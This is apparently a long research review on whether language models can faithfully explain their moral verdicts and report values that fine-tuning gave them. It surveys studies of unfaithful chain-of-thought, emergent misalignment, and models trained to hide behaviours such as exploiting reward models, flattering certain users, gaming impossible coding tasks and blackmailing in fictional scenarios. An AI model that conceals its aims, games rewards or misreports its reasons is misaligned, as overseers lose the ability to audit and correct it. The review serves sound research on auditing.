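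The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including a trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. They used three styles of prompt and collected more than 600 answers. Another model rated 86% of the answers at stage 5 or 6, the top two stages on Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, compared with roughly 20% for people. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61.

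For most models, the stage of the argument was fairly strongly associated with the choice (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often argued from universal principles and then chose an action that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling". They propose that alignment training, which rewards answers that raters find ethical, has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development it normally reflects.

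The mismatch is suspicious, but the stated reason may still have been a cause. Kohlberg scored people's arguments rather than their answers, and people at any stage can conclude that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so a choice alone doesn't reveal a stage without further assumptions. A model might also give weight to a principle and still choose against it. If it says that every life has equal worth and then tells Heinz to obey the law, its concern for life may have made that answer less likely without changing it. We could test this by making the wife's illness harmless and checking whether the model becomes more willing to condemn the theft.

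A close match between a model's reason and its verdict would also be weak evidence that the reason produced the verdict. GPT-5.2's reason in the swerving-car dilemma fitted its choice, and the mismatch appeared only when the researchers swapped the sexes. Kasat and colleagues never changed a feature of a case, so their study can identify obviously incoherent answers but not false answers that are coherent.

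They also make rather too much of the steady stage scores by describing them as identical outputs for different problems. Two answers can both be at stage 5 and cite quite different facts. The scores do suggest that the lofty tone of an explanation carries little information. If a model appeals to human dignity in both a stolen-loaf case and a runaway-trolley case, readers can't tell from that appeal what decided either one.

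### What researchers can see inside

All of this evidence comes from text, so it misses any cause that a model doesn't write down. In principle, researchers could look for such causes in the model's activations. Two studies have tried something like this with moral questions, though neither was designed to check explanations.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* had models reason in four steps, and had another model score each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and only about one chain of reasoning in six kept the same leading theory throughout. The leading theory typically got about 35 points, compared with 20 each in an even split, and many of the changes may therefore be shifts of emphasis. Even so, they make it harder to identify a single reason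 for a verdict, and a model that considers duty, character and consequences in turn but cites only duty has at least simplified its reasoning.

The researchers also manipulated the reasons by asking six OpenAI models to judge 100 scenarios, either reasoning freely in steps or sticking to one assigned theory. The models agreed with the benchmarks' standard answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned freely and 53.4% when they were assigned a theory. This is some evidence that the kind of reasons a model writes affects its verdicts, although the instruction may also have changed the verdicts directly.

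Probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a piece of information from a model's activations, could partly recover the mix of theories at each step in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their error was 17% to 22% lower than that of a guess based on the typical mix for the step. But the probes used activations from the end of each step, so they may only have detected the kind of argument the model had just written. They could do that whether the reason was sincere or made up.

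Changing the activations would be better evidence of a cause, and the researchers tried this by pushing both models toward the pattern found in consistent reasoning. Before the push, both models' answers were slightly more accurate when their reasoning was consistent. Afterwards, that gap grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. These small changes are hard to attribute to the push because the altered models also ran in a compressed form, while the originals did not. The results are therefore very weak evidence about whether the stated reasons caused the verdicts.

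*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined a single small model on 54 prompts, keeping one response to each. The study used Transluce, a tool that lists the most active neurons (individual units in the network) with an AI-written description of what each responds to. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The first such neuron was typically third on the list for trolley problems and ninth for other dilemmas and policy questions.

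Other neurons and groups of neurons seemed to respond to the prompt's wording. For example, when one prompt said that five people were tied up, a group labeled with physical restraint and bondage appeared. Dasdan and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the model's ethical explanations merely cover up word association. Many neurons without an ethical label could work together to produce a moral judgment, and a highly active neuron may not affect the answer.

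Their 31 trolley variants, all with five lives against one, include a pair that resembles the swerving car. With five wealthy people on one track and one homeless person on the other, the model said it would "do nothing" and let the five die. With five homeless people and one wealthy person, it recommended pulling the lever. Each prompt got only one response, so the difference may be chance. If it held up over many runs, the number of lives couldn't be the whole explanation. The neuron readings also come from different runs than the verdicts, so they can't show what was active when the model made this choice.

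Dasdan and colleagues describe their study as observational and leave causal questions to later work. To test a model's explanation against its internal processing, researchers would have to suppress whatever represents "homeless" inside the model while it decides, see whether the verdict changes, and compare the result with the reasons the model gave.

### Scoring the reasons against a changed case

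Few researchers have tested whether a model's explanation of a moral verdict helps predict its verdict when the case changes. Mayne and colleagues did so for self-driving car dilemmas, one of seven subjects in their prediction test. They used pairs of dilemmas in which the second changed who was in the two groups but kept the type of comparison, such as men against women. If a model's explanation identified what moved its first verdict, it should have helped predictors guess the second.

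The explanations hardly helped predictors on these dilemmas. The average gain was only 6%, and it was negative for all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was −30%, which means that if predictors had been right 80% of the time without its explanations, they would have been right 74% of the time with them. A model's own explanations had an advantage of only 0.9 points over another model's on these dilemmas, compared with 4.6 points for breast cancer.

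There is only slight evidence that models hide embarrassing reasons. Dilemmas about social status, such as doctors against criminals, were only about 1.1 times as likely as the others to produce an explanation that misled every predictor. The swerving-car case, in which sex seems to have decided the verdict, is more troubling, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like GPT-5.2 on it. But the researchers picked out this example, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

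The 6% figure needn't mean that models are especially bad at explaining moral verdicts, because the subjects differ in difficulty and in the variety of their cases. Each model also answered each dilemma only once, and if it was close to undecided, no explanation could have made its next answer predictable. The test also measures prediction, not whether the explanation names the feature that changed. A model could truthfully say that it saved the group with more children, but this might not help a predictor with a case that has no children.

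Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, come closer to a removal test. They added cues, such as the user's opinion, to moral questions and checked whether another model could tell from the chain of thought if the answer depended on the cue. They mainly study training, but they also show how GPT-OSS-120B reasoned beforehand. In one case, a woman eats the last donut, which her husband had said he would have in the morning, and then teases him about it until he loses his temper. Asked whether this was really a big deal, the model says yes. When the user adds, "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?", it says no.

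In its reasoning, the model notes that the user thinks the answer is no, then argues that taking the donut is minor and perhaps rude, but probably not morally unacceptable. The reasoning mentions the user's opinion but doesn't give it as a reason for the verdict, so Hase and Potts aren't quite right when they write that it doesn't mention the opinion. A keyword search would count this as disclosure, whereas a test like that of Zhou and colleagues, which checks what the answer depended on, would count it as an omission. The second is surely closer to what the user needs to know, because taking the donut was just as minor before she gave her opinion, when the model's answer was yes.

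The donut and tea cases show the same kind of failure. The model moved toward the user's opinion in the first and against the narrator who defended himself in the second, but both times the quoted reasons cite facts that were already present. Hase and Potts measured this over many questions, using a score out of 100 that counts both missed and falsely reported influence. On two sets of ethical questions, the model scored at least 31 points lower before training than after, so the donut case is unlikely to be a fluke.

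There is little other evidence. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work by Matton and colleagues, who also found explanations less faithful on ethical issues, and Guo and colleagues tested models that they had trained on Reddit disputes. Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Hase and Potts asked a model why it had reached its verdict and counted how often it named the feature they had changed. For an ordinary quarrel like the one over the diary, we know quite a lot about what can change a model's verdict, but we have only scattered examples of the reasons it gives when its verdict changes.

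## Can models report values that fine-tuning has given them?

A model that can't explain a particular verdict might still describe its general values correctly, such as giving a lot of weight to intentions. Such descriptions are hard to check because nobody knows exactly what values a commercial chatbot has. Researchers therefore instill a value through fine-tuning and then ask the model about it.

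Researchers call it behavioral self-awareness when the model correctly describes the new tendency with no examples of it in the prompt. The term covers any such description, however the model arrives at it.

### Designing the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can report how much secrecy matters to it when it judges wrongdoing. If she trained it to dislike secrecy, a correct report would be weak evidence of this, because the model could guess the answer from common sense, like the observers in the crisis-center study. So she chooses the weight on secrecy at random, and about half the time she has to train a model to favor people who kept quiet.

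She then writes training examples that follow the value. Each describes two wrongdoers and identifies the one to excuse. She never writes that secrecy counts in anyone's favor, so the model can't later report the value by repeating a sentence from its training.

Next, she checks whether the training worked by giving the model new pairs and inferring from its choices what it now favors. Training can have a different effect than intended, as Liu and colleagues found when models leaned further toward a majority opinion than their data did. If the model learned only a slight liking for secrecy and says so, its report is accurate, even if she wanted to teach it a strong one. She should therefore compare the report with the value the model learned rather than the one she intended.

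She asks about the value in a fresh conversation because, if the model's choices were still in the prompt, the model could work out the value from them, as any outsider could.

Finally, she asks the untrained model the same thing. Fine-tuning may not remove all of a model's earlier preferences, so the learned values could be a mixture of random and common-sense ones. A model could then do fairly well by guessing the common-sense part, and the untrained model's score shows how well a model can score by guessing.

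### A hundred characters with random tastes

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height.

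For each attribute, the researchers drew a preference weight at random between −100 and +100. (These are separate from the network's own weights.) A high positive weight means that the character wants more of the attribute, and a high negative weight means that he wants less. An option's score is the weighted sum of its attributes:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Here *w* is the preference weight and *a* is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The character picks the option with the higher score.

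The same rule would work for moral choices. In this invented case, a character with three preference weights chooses to excuse either the woman who read her flatmate's diary or a man who sold his brother's guitar and hid the sale for years.

| Attribute | Weight | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good intentions | +20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harm done | −70 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Secrecy | +50 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Score | | 5 | 10 |

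The woman's score is 18 − 28 + 15 = 5 and the man's is 2 − 42 + 50 = 10, so the character excuses the man. If the weight on secrecy were −50 instead of 50, the scores would be −25 and −90, and the character would excuse the woman. A model relying on common sense would expect the character to excuse the woman, so it would misreport the values of the character whose weight on secrecy is 50.

One choice reveals very little about the weights, since a character who cared only about secrecy would also have excused the man. Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. They then had the model make 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best explained those choices.

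To get the model's own account, the researchers asked it to imagine making another decision for the character but to answer only with how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character, again in separate conversations, and averaged the answers.

| Correlation with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers aimed for | .84 | .87 |
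| Trained model's reports | .54 | .50 |
| Untrained model's reports | .10 | −.01 |

The trained models clearly reported something that the untrained ones couldn't guess, but a correlation of .54 is only moderate. At that level, a model would correctly report whether a character wants more or less of an attribute roughly two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. The true accuracy may be a little higher, because 50 choices aren't enough to determine five weights exactly. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations.

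The task was easier than the one a chatbot faces when a user asks about its values, because the model could see the five relevant attributes and only had to give a number for each. In the diary case, a model could give accurate numbers for intentions, harm and secrecy but never mention the narrator, because the narrator was not on the list.

The preferences also belonged to characters rather than to the model. Knowing what Macbeth wants in a condo is perhaps more like a novelist's knowledge of a character than like self-knowledge. This may not matter much, because the same researchers later got similar results when the model made its own choices.

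It probably matters more that the preferences weren't moral. A model has no stock answer about how Macbeth feels about high ceilings, but it has many about fairness and honesty. When describing itself, it could give one of those instead of reporting a moral value that fine-tuning had instilled.

### Risk, insecure code and a word game

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues studied broader tendencies. Betley and colleagues trained some models to always take the risky option in various made-up scenarios, and others to always take the safe one. The training examples didn't label which option was risky. In a new conversation with no examples, the models could say with some accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse.

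Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used open models to repeat this experiment and two others from the same work. For the other two, they trained one model to write code with security flaws and another to play a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the user to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing what it is doing.

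| Trained tendency | Model | Answers that fit the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% |

The questions were direct ones, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" One question about the word game was which of ten listed words the model wanted the user to say.

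Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models answered before training, so the table doesn't show how much of each figure is due to training. Another of their experiments offers a partial comparison. When they altered the Qwen model to make it risk-seeking instead, only about 20% of its answers described its code as insecure, so most of the 82% probably comes from the training on insecure code.

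These tests are much easier for a model to pass than the one with the characters, in which Plunkett and colleagues compared 500 reported numbers with 500 learned ones. Here, a model can describe its attitude to risk correctly with one word. It will pass even if training has only made it more likely to say "risk" in any context.

### Models that became harmful

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to morality. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Afterwards, the largest trivia-trained model advised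 a user to raise their voice and make threats to get their way in relationships. The researchers then tried to realign each model by training it on correct answers or secure code.

The test for harm used 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, prejudice or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another model scored the most harmful of the ten answers.

For the self-ratings, the researchers asked each model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. The model chose between the two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well certain statements described it. In the fourth, less direct test, the researchers told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then noted which language it used. None of these prompts showed the model its earlier behavior.

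The table gives measured harm followed by self-rated harm, both from 0 to 1.

| Fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .07 / .00 | .08 / .00 | .07 / .06 |
| Wrong trivia | .80 / .64 | .60 / .59 | .73 / .63 |
| Wrong trivia, then right | .18 / .00 | .52 / .26 | .60 / .17 |
| Insecure code | .41 / .59 | .56 / .24 | .21 / .27 |
| Insecure code, then secure | .17 / .08 | .32 / .31 | .23 / .31 |

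Across the 15 models, measured and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of .79, so ranking the models by either measure gives much the same order. The largest model's self-rating, for example, rose when the model became harmful and fell when it improved.

The overall correlation is somewhat higher because it includes the three models without extra training, which were harmless and rated themselves as harmless. Among the twelve fine-tuned models, the correlation in the published scores is about .66. Among the four small realigned ones, the more harmful models rated themselves less harmful. The nano model trained on wrong and then right trivia was the most harmful of the four and rated itself the least harmful. Realignment cut its measured harm only from .73 to .60 but its self-rated harm from .63 to .17, so an auditor who relied on the self-rating would think the problem was mostly fixed.

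Some of this gap may come from the measurements. The harm score uses the worst of ten answers, while the self-rating is an average over hundreds. A model that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful could fairly give itself a low harm rating. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend self-reports only as a supplement to testing behavior, which seems right even on their more favorable reading.

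The trivia results also have a less interesting explanation. The researchers didn't choose harmfulness at random, and the training taught the models to give wrong answers. Ordinary GPT-4.1 says that it is harmless, so a model that has learned to answer wrongly might say that it is harmful for the same reason that it gets a capital city wrong. If training has also made the model harmful, that answer happens to be correct.

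### Two accounts of the same moral values

A moral questionnaire in the same experiment gives some support to this explanation. Vaugrante and colleagues had the models fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, in which respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them. The statements cover care, equality, loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (roughly, that people should get what they deserve). The researchers also asked the models directly which side of each foundation they were on, such as care or harm.

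Both scores range from −0.5 to +0.5. Negative scores are in the direction the original models usually leaned when they described themselves, and positive scores are in the opposite direction. These are the scores for the largest model before and after training on wrong trivia.

| Foundation | Questionnaire, before | Questionnaire, after | Self-description, before | Self-description, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
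| Care | −.50 | +.25 | −.49 | +.20 |
| Equality | +.23 | −.33 | −.47 | +.26 |
| Proportionality | −.34 | +.24 | −.34 | +.21 |
| Loyalty | −.11 | +.13 | −.46 | +.23 |
| Authority | −.31 | +.24 | +.04 | −.06 |
| Purity | +.23 | −.23 | −.42 | +.21 |

Every score changed sign after training, including those where the model's questionnaire answers and self-descriptions had originally disagreed. On equality, the original model leaned one way in the questionnaire and the other way when it described itself, and training reversed both. That would be unlikely if the model had become consistently callous, but we would expect it if the model had learned to give the opposite of its usual answer. Learning to reverse answers doesn't explain all the harmful behavior, since the advice to make threats isn't simply a wrong answer, but it makes the self-ratings weaker evidence that the model can report its values.

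Training on insecure code made the models' questionnaire answers and self-descriptions diverge. The largest model's average questionnaire score went from −.14 to −.41, while its self-description moved from −.36 to +.04, close to neutral. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to ambiguous items in the questionnaire. They may be right, but then the comparison is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

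The larger problem is that both accounts are self-reports. A model that agrees with statements about caring for people and then describes itself as caring is consistent, but neither answer shows how it would judge anyone. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's description of itself with its verdicts on many cases.

### Did the training teach the description too?

All of these results face the same objection. Fine-tuning that makes a model take risks might also teach it to say that it takes risks, without the report depending on the behavior. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025) calls this "causal bypassing" because the report bypasses the thing it describes. In the paper's example, the model has stored the fact "I am risk-seeking" and would keep reporting it even if it somehow stopped taking risks.

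Using random values and fresh conversations rules out only the ways of answering correctly that don't need the training. The training could still have produced the behavior and the reports separately. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two might be due to "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)". Plunkett and colleagues likewise acknowledge that instilling the preferences may have created a disposition to report them, without any introspection.

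Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model to take or avoid risks by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The adapter added nearly the same pattern to the model's activations whatever the text was about, even for a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. In the version trained to avoid risks, the words most closely associated with this pattern included "cautious" and "lowering".

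They then trained a single pattern directly and added it to the original model, without an adapter. The model described its attitude to risk as well as the fine-tuned one did. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results for insecure code and the word game. In these cases, training seems to push the model toward a general idea such as risk, affecting both what it chooses and how it describes itself.

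This is a common cause, but it differs slightly from the stored fact in the example. If the same push produces both the choices and the description, removing it should remove both, so the report would stay accurate as the model changed. That might satisfy an auditor, but the model still wouldn't be reporting anything it had detected about how it chooses. Similarly, someone in a reckless mood may drive fast and talk about how much he likes danger without having noticed how he drives.

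A constant push can't explain the results with the characters, because it would affect Macbeth's choice of condos and Thor's choice of refrigerators in the same way. A push that applies only when a particular name appears might explain them. Wang and colleagues also taught Gemma facts about cities known only by codenames such as "City 12345", by adding a pattern only where the codename appeared. Training could attach a set of tastes to Macbeth's name in a similar way, though nobody has shown that it does.

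Wang and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of Betley and colleagues' results. They trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Gemma learned this almost perfectly but couldn't report that its behavior depended on a trigger. In the diary case, the first-person story is the trigger for leniency, so a model might be able to report that it is lenient in general but not that it is more lenient toward whoever is speaking to it.

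### The same behavior with opposite descriptions

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that models that behave equally badly often describe themselves differently. If these descriptions came from the models' behavior, they should be much the same. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B separately on six sets of harmful examples, then showed each version descriptions of two AI systems, one well-behaved and one not, and asked which it resembled more.

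| Training data | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten tries | Picks the badly behaved system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |

Bad medical advice and bad legal advice seem like very similar training data, and fine-tuning on either made the model about equally harmful. But one fine-tuned version nearly always identified with the badly behaved system, while the other never did. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data caused the difference.

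The models differed just as much in how well they recognized their own writing. When shown a harmful answer it had given and a harmless alternative, the version trained on financial advice correctly picked its own answer 99% of the time, while the version trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference.

The contrast is weaker when the models rate themselves on a scale. The three versions that always picked the well-behaved system rated their misalignment between .28 and .41, compared with .04 for the original model. So their self-descriptions had moved somewhat in the right direction, but not enough to change a forced choice.

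These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were observing their own tendencies. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data trains a model to play a malicious character, which will then say that it is malicious. Other data apparently trains the behavior without the character's self-image. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that the activation pattern separating harmful from harmless answers was almost unrelated to the one separating bad from good self-descriptions.

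Similarly, the realigned nano model's self-description in the GPT-4.1 experiment improved a great deal, while its behavior barely improved. Training can evidently change either one without the other, so an accurate self-description after fine-tuning may be largely due to a fortunate choice of data.

### Newer models and longer training

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with the characters on Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. Dillon Plunkett worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it used different models and followed them throughout training.

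Qwen3 models of every size learned the preferences well, but far fewer reported them accurately. The weights behind their choices correlated at around .9 with the weights the researchers had chosen. Before the training, all but the smallest model had described their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. After training on random preferences, common sense no longer guided the choices, and accuracy began to recover only in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Two smaller models' reports ended up worse than chance. Of the two Gemma 4 models, only the larger gave accurate reports.

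In a further run with the largest Qwen3 model, accurate reports came long after accurate choices.

| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The training data included no examples of reports in either period. The delay is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that a model learns to describe a preference automatically when it learns the preference. It doesn't rule out that the model learns the description separately and more slowly, with the same examples continuing to strengthen it after the choices have almost stopped improving.

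Atkinson and colleagues offer another explanation. A network processes text in a series of layers, and a model may be able to describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words. The researchers removed parts of the adapter layer by layer and found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the version that reported them accurately.

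The researchers tested this more directly on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, which hadn't learned to report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. This is better evidence than the comparison over time, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences. But it isn't conclusive, because early layers may also be a good place to store a separate description of the preferences.

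Their last experiment tested whether choices and reports rely on the same parts of the network. They taught single characters to 32 pairs of models and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to each task. On a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated, the two sets of contributions had an average similarity of .34 in models with accurate reports and .08 in models with inaccurate reports.

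This overlap is the strongest evidence here against the objection, because there would be no particular reason for it if the description were completely separate from the preference. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the 3,000-step version and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version. The 32 pairs are therefore closer to one comparison repeated 32 times, and the longer training may have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to accuracy. We would also expect shared parts from the kind of push that Wang and colleagues found, which needs no self-observation.

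### Tendencies that nobody instilled

A user who asks a chatbot about its values wants to know about the ones it already has. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their existing tendencies, such as giving in to pressure, lying or showing demographic bias, using nine sets of behavioral tests and a dozen model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often a model showed each tendency in different situations and asked the model to predict those rates.

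When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at .04. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24, but it was .28 when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general". So the models' predictions about themselves contained little that they wouldn't have predicted about any AI. The leading models predicted their own behavior no better than smaller ones did.

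These correlations are consistent with the earlier results because they measure whether a model knows in which situations it behaves worse. A model that knew only its average rate would score zero. GPT-4o's reports of how it already weighed different factors when choosing for new characters correlated at .46 with its choices, although common sense could explain much of that.

Developers may also have trained models to describe themselves favorably. The models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which is fairly close to the leniency in the diary case. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so, in any subject. Its actual rate varied by subject, and other models' average behavior predicted that variation better than any of Llama's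 self-reports.

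## Can models say which training gave them a value?

Even if Llama had correctly predicted how often it gives in when a user objects, it would not have identified where that tendency came from. The tests with instilled values have the same limitation, because researchers asked the models what they favored, not which training had made them favor it.

A model can describe its training correctly because it has read a description of it, just as a person can know where she was born because her parents told her. It might instead detect some trace that the training left in its weights, and only then would its account be self-knowledge. If the account comes from reading, a false document could make it false.

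### Reading about one's own training

Soon after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, Richard Weiss got it to recite a long document about Claude's values. The document was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was part of Claude's training. Anthropic released the full text in January 2026 as Claude's constitution.

Opus had reproduced some of its training material, as its developer confirmed. This shows that the material was in the training data, but Opus could have recited it just as well if the material had never affected its values.

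Later models may learn about the constitution from other people's writing. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi predicts that discussion of it will spread throughout the training data. Future Claude models could then learn how Anthropic trains Claude the same way they learn the capital of France. Models from other companies would be trained on the same texts, even though these don't describe how those models were trained, and texts about an older Claude may not be true of a newer one.

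Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's self-report is evidence only if it is about the model making it and depends on the state it describes. A memorized account of training can fail both conditions. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, and the models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model may know facts about Claude without applying them to itself. And a model that has read about the role of human ratings in training would presumably keep citing them even if its developer had stopped using them.

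Šekrst also traced one kind of self-description to the training stage that produced it. The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training data and copies of the models from many points in training. The stock phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious were almost absent from the pretraining text, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the models describe themselves as AIs by default. Later training on preferred and rejected answers suppressed their remaining claims to be conscious.

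Šekrst learned this by counting phrases and comparing saved copies of the models, and could not have learned it from the models' answers. Šekrst compares asking a model about itself to asking whether ice cream is sweet, since the answer doesn't reveal when someone added the sugar. Most of the trained self-description also disappeared when Šekrst left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may describe themselves more consistently.

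A developer could train a model to give a false account of its origins. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five conceptions of what a model is. They removed every answer that expressed a preference or a value judgment, so the dialogues taught only how to answer questions about identity. A developer could just as easily write dialogues in which a model says it learned honesty from human ratings, whether or not it did.

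### What kind of trace could training leave?

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small updates, and the model runs on the result:

final weights = original weights + update 1 + update 2 + … + update *n*

Training adds many updates to a model's original weights, and the resulting sum doesn't record the separate updates, just as you can't tell from 12 whether someone added 7 and 5 or 9 and 3. Two quite different kinds of training could therefore, in principle, leave a model with nearly the same weights, though they usually change the weights differently. A model might be able to detect some of those differences, but it would have to do so without a copy of its original weights to compare against.

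Some causes are also harder to recover because the model never saw them. Reinforcement learning ratings affect the weights but don't appear in the text the model processes. Kutasov and colleagues provide a clear example with written instructions. They first tried to reduce blackmail and similar behavior in fictional scenarios by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resists temptation. This cut the rate only from 22% to 15%.

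They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training on the responses. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. The instruction was therefore an important cause of the model's better behavior, even though the model was never trained on the instruction itself. At most, the model could guess from its behavior that someone had used such an instruction.

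### One adapter for many altered models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train models to describe what fine-tuning had done to them. They fine-tuned many copies of an ordinary model, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, to each have a different behavior. One copy played down fire risks, another always chose the cheapest home, and another brought up tidal pools in any context. The main experiments used about 100 copies for each of six types of behavior.

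They then trained a single adapter to work with all the copies. At each step they took several copies, asked each a general question such as whether it did anything unusual, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct description more likely. If *M* is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy *i* its behavior and *A* the new adapter, training minimizes

loss(*A*) = −average of log P(correct description | question), using *M* + Δᵢ + *A*

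Only the adapter *A* changes during this training. Since the same *A* has to produce a different description for each copy, it can't succeed by memorizing one answer and has to use Δᵢ's effect on the model. The researchers later trained *A* to favor accurate reports over invented ones. They could then attach it to a new model whose behavior it had not been trained to describe.

The adapter worked on models that other researchers had trained in different ways. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviors, such as deferring too readily to users, and were trained further not to admit them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least some of the time. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behavior in 59% of attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. However, the agent had ten guesses per attempt and needed only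 one to be correct.

The most telling result about origins comes from a model trained to exploit a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models tend to overrate answers with certain features, and this model was trained to have dozens of habits that exploit such biases and to conceal what it was doing. Asked 100 general questions, it reported 2 of 52 such habits without the adapter and 16 with it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the purpose of all the habits.

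Similarly, in the diary case, a model with an adapter might report that it excuses narrators, praises users' plans and rarely contradicts anyone, but not that all three habits win approval. An auditor who knew only about the habits might correct them one at a time and leave the aim of winning approval, which would produce new ones.

The adapter may have missed the aim because it was trained to describe one behavior per copy, never to explain why several go together. But even if the model had admitted that it seeks high scores, it would not have identified the training that gave it this aim. Its makers had used invented documents and example behavior, then trained it on pairs of answers to stop it from revealing the aim. A reader who knew only that the model seeks high scores would naturally, but wrongly, assume that it had acquired the habit through reinforcement learning.

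### Behaviors that were there from the start

The adapter is best at reporting what has changed since the original model. To test whether it could also report older behaviors, Shenoy and colleagues used two models from AuditBench. One gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, similar to the leniency toward one person in the diary case. The other wrote programs that only appeared to solve impossible problems. Neither model reported its behavior when asked directly.

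When the researchers added these behaviors after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviors, the rates were 8% and 10%.

The setup partly explains the drop. In the second case, every copy used to train the adapter had the older behavior, but none of the correct answers mentioned it, so the adapter was in effect trained to leave it out. Shenoy and colleagues find it surprising that the behavior appeared in the reports at all, and take this as a sign that the adapter had learned something general about how to report behavior.

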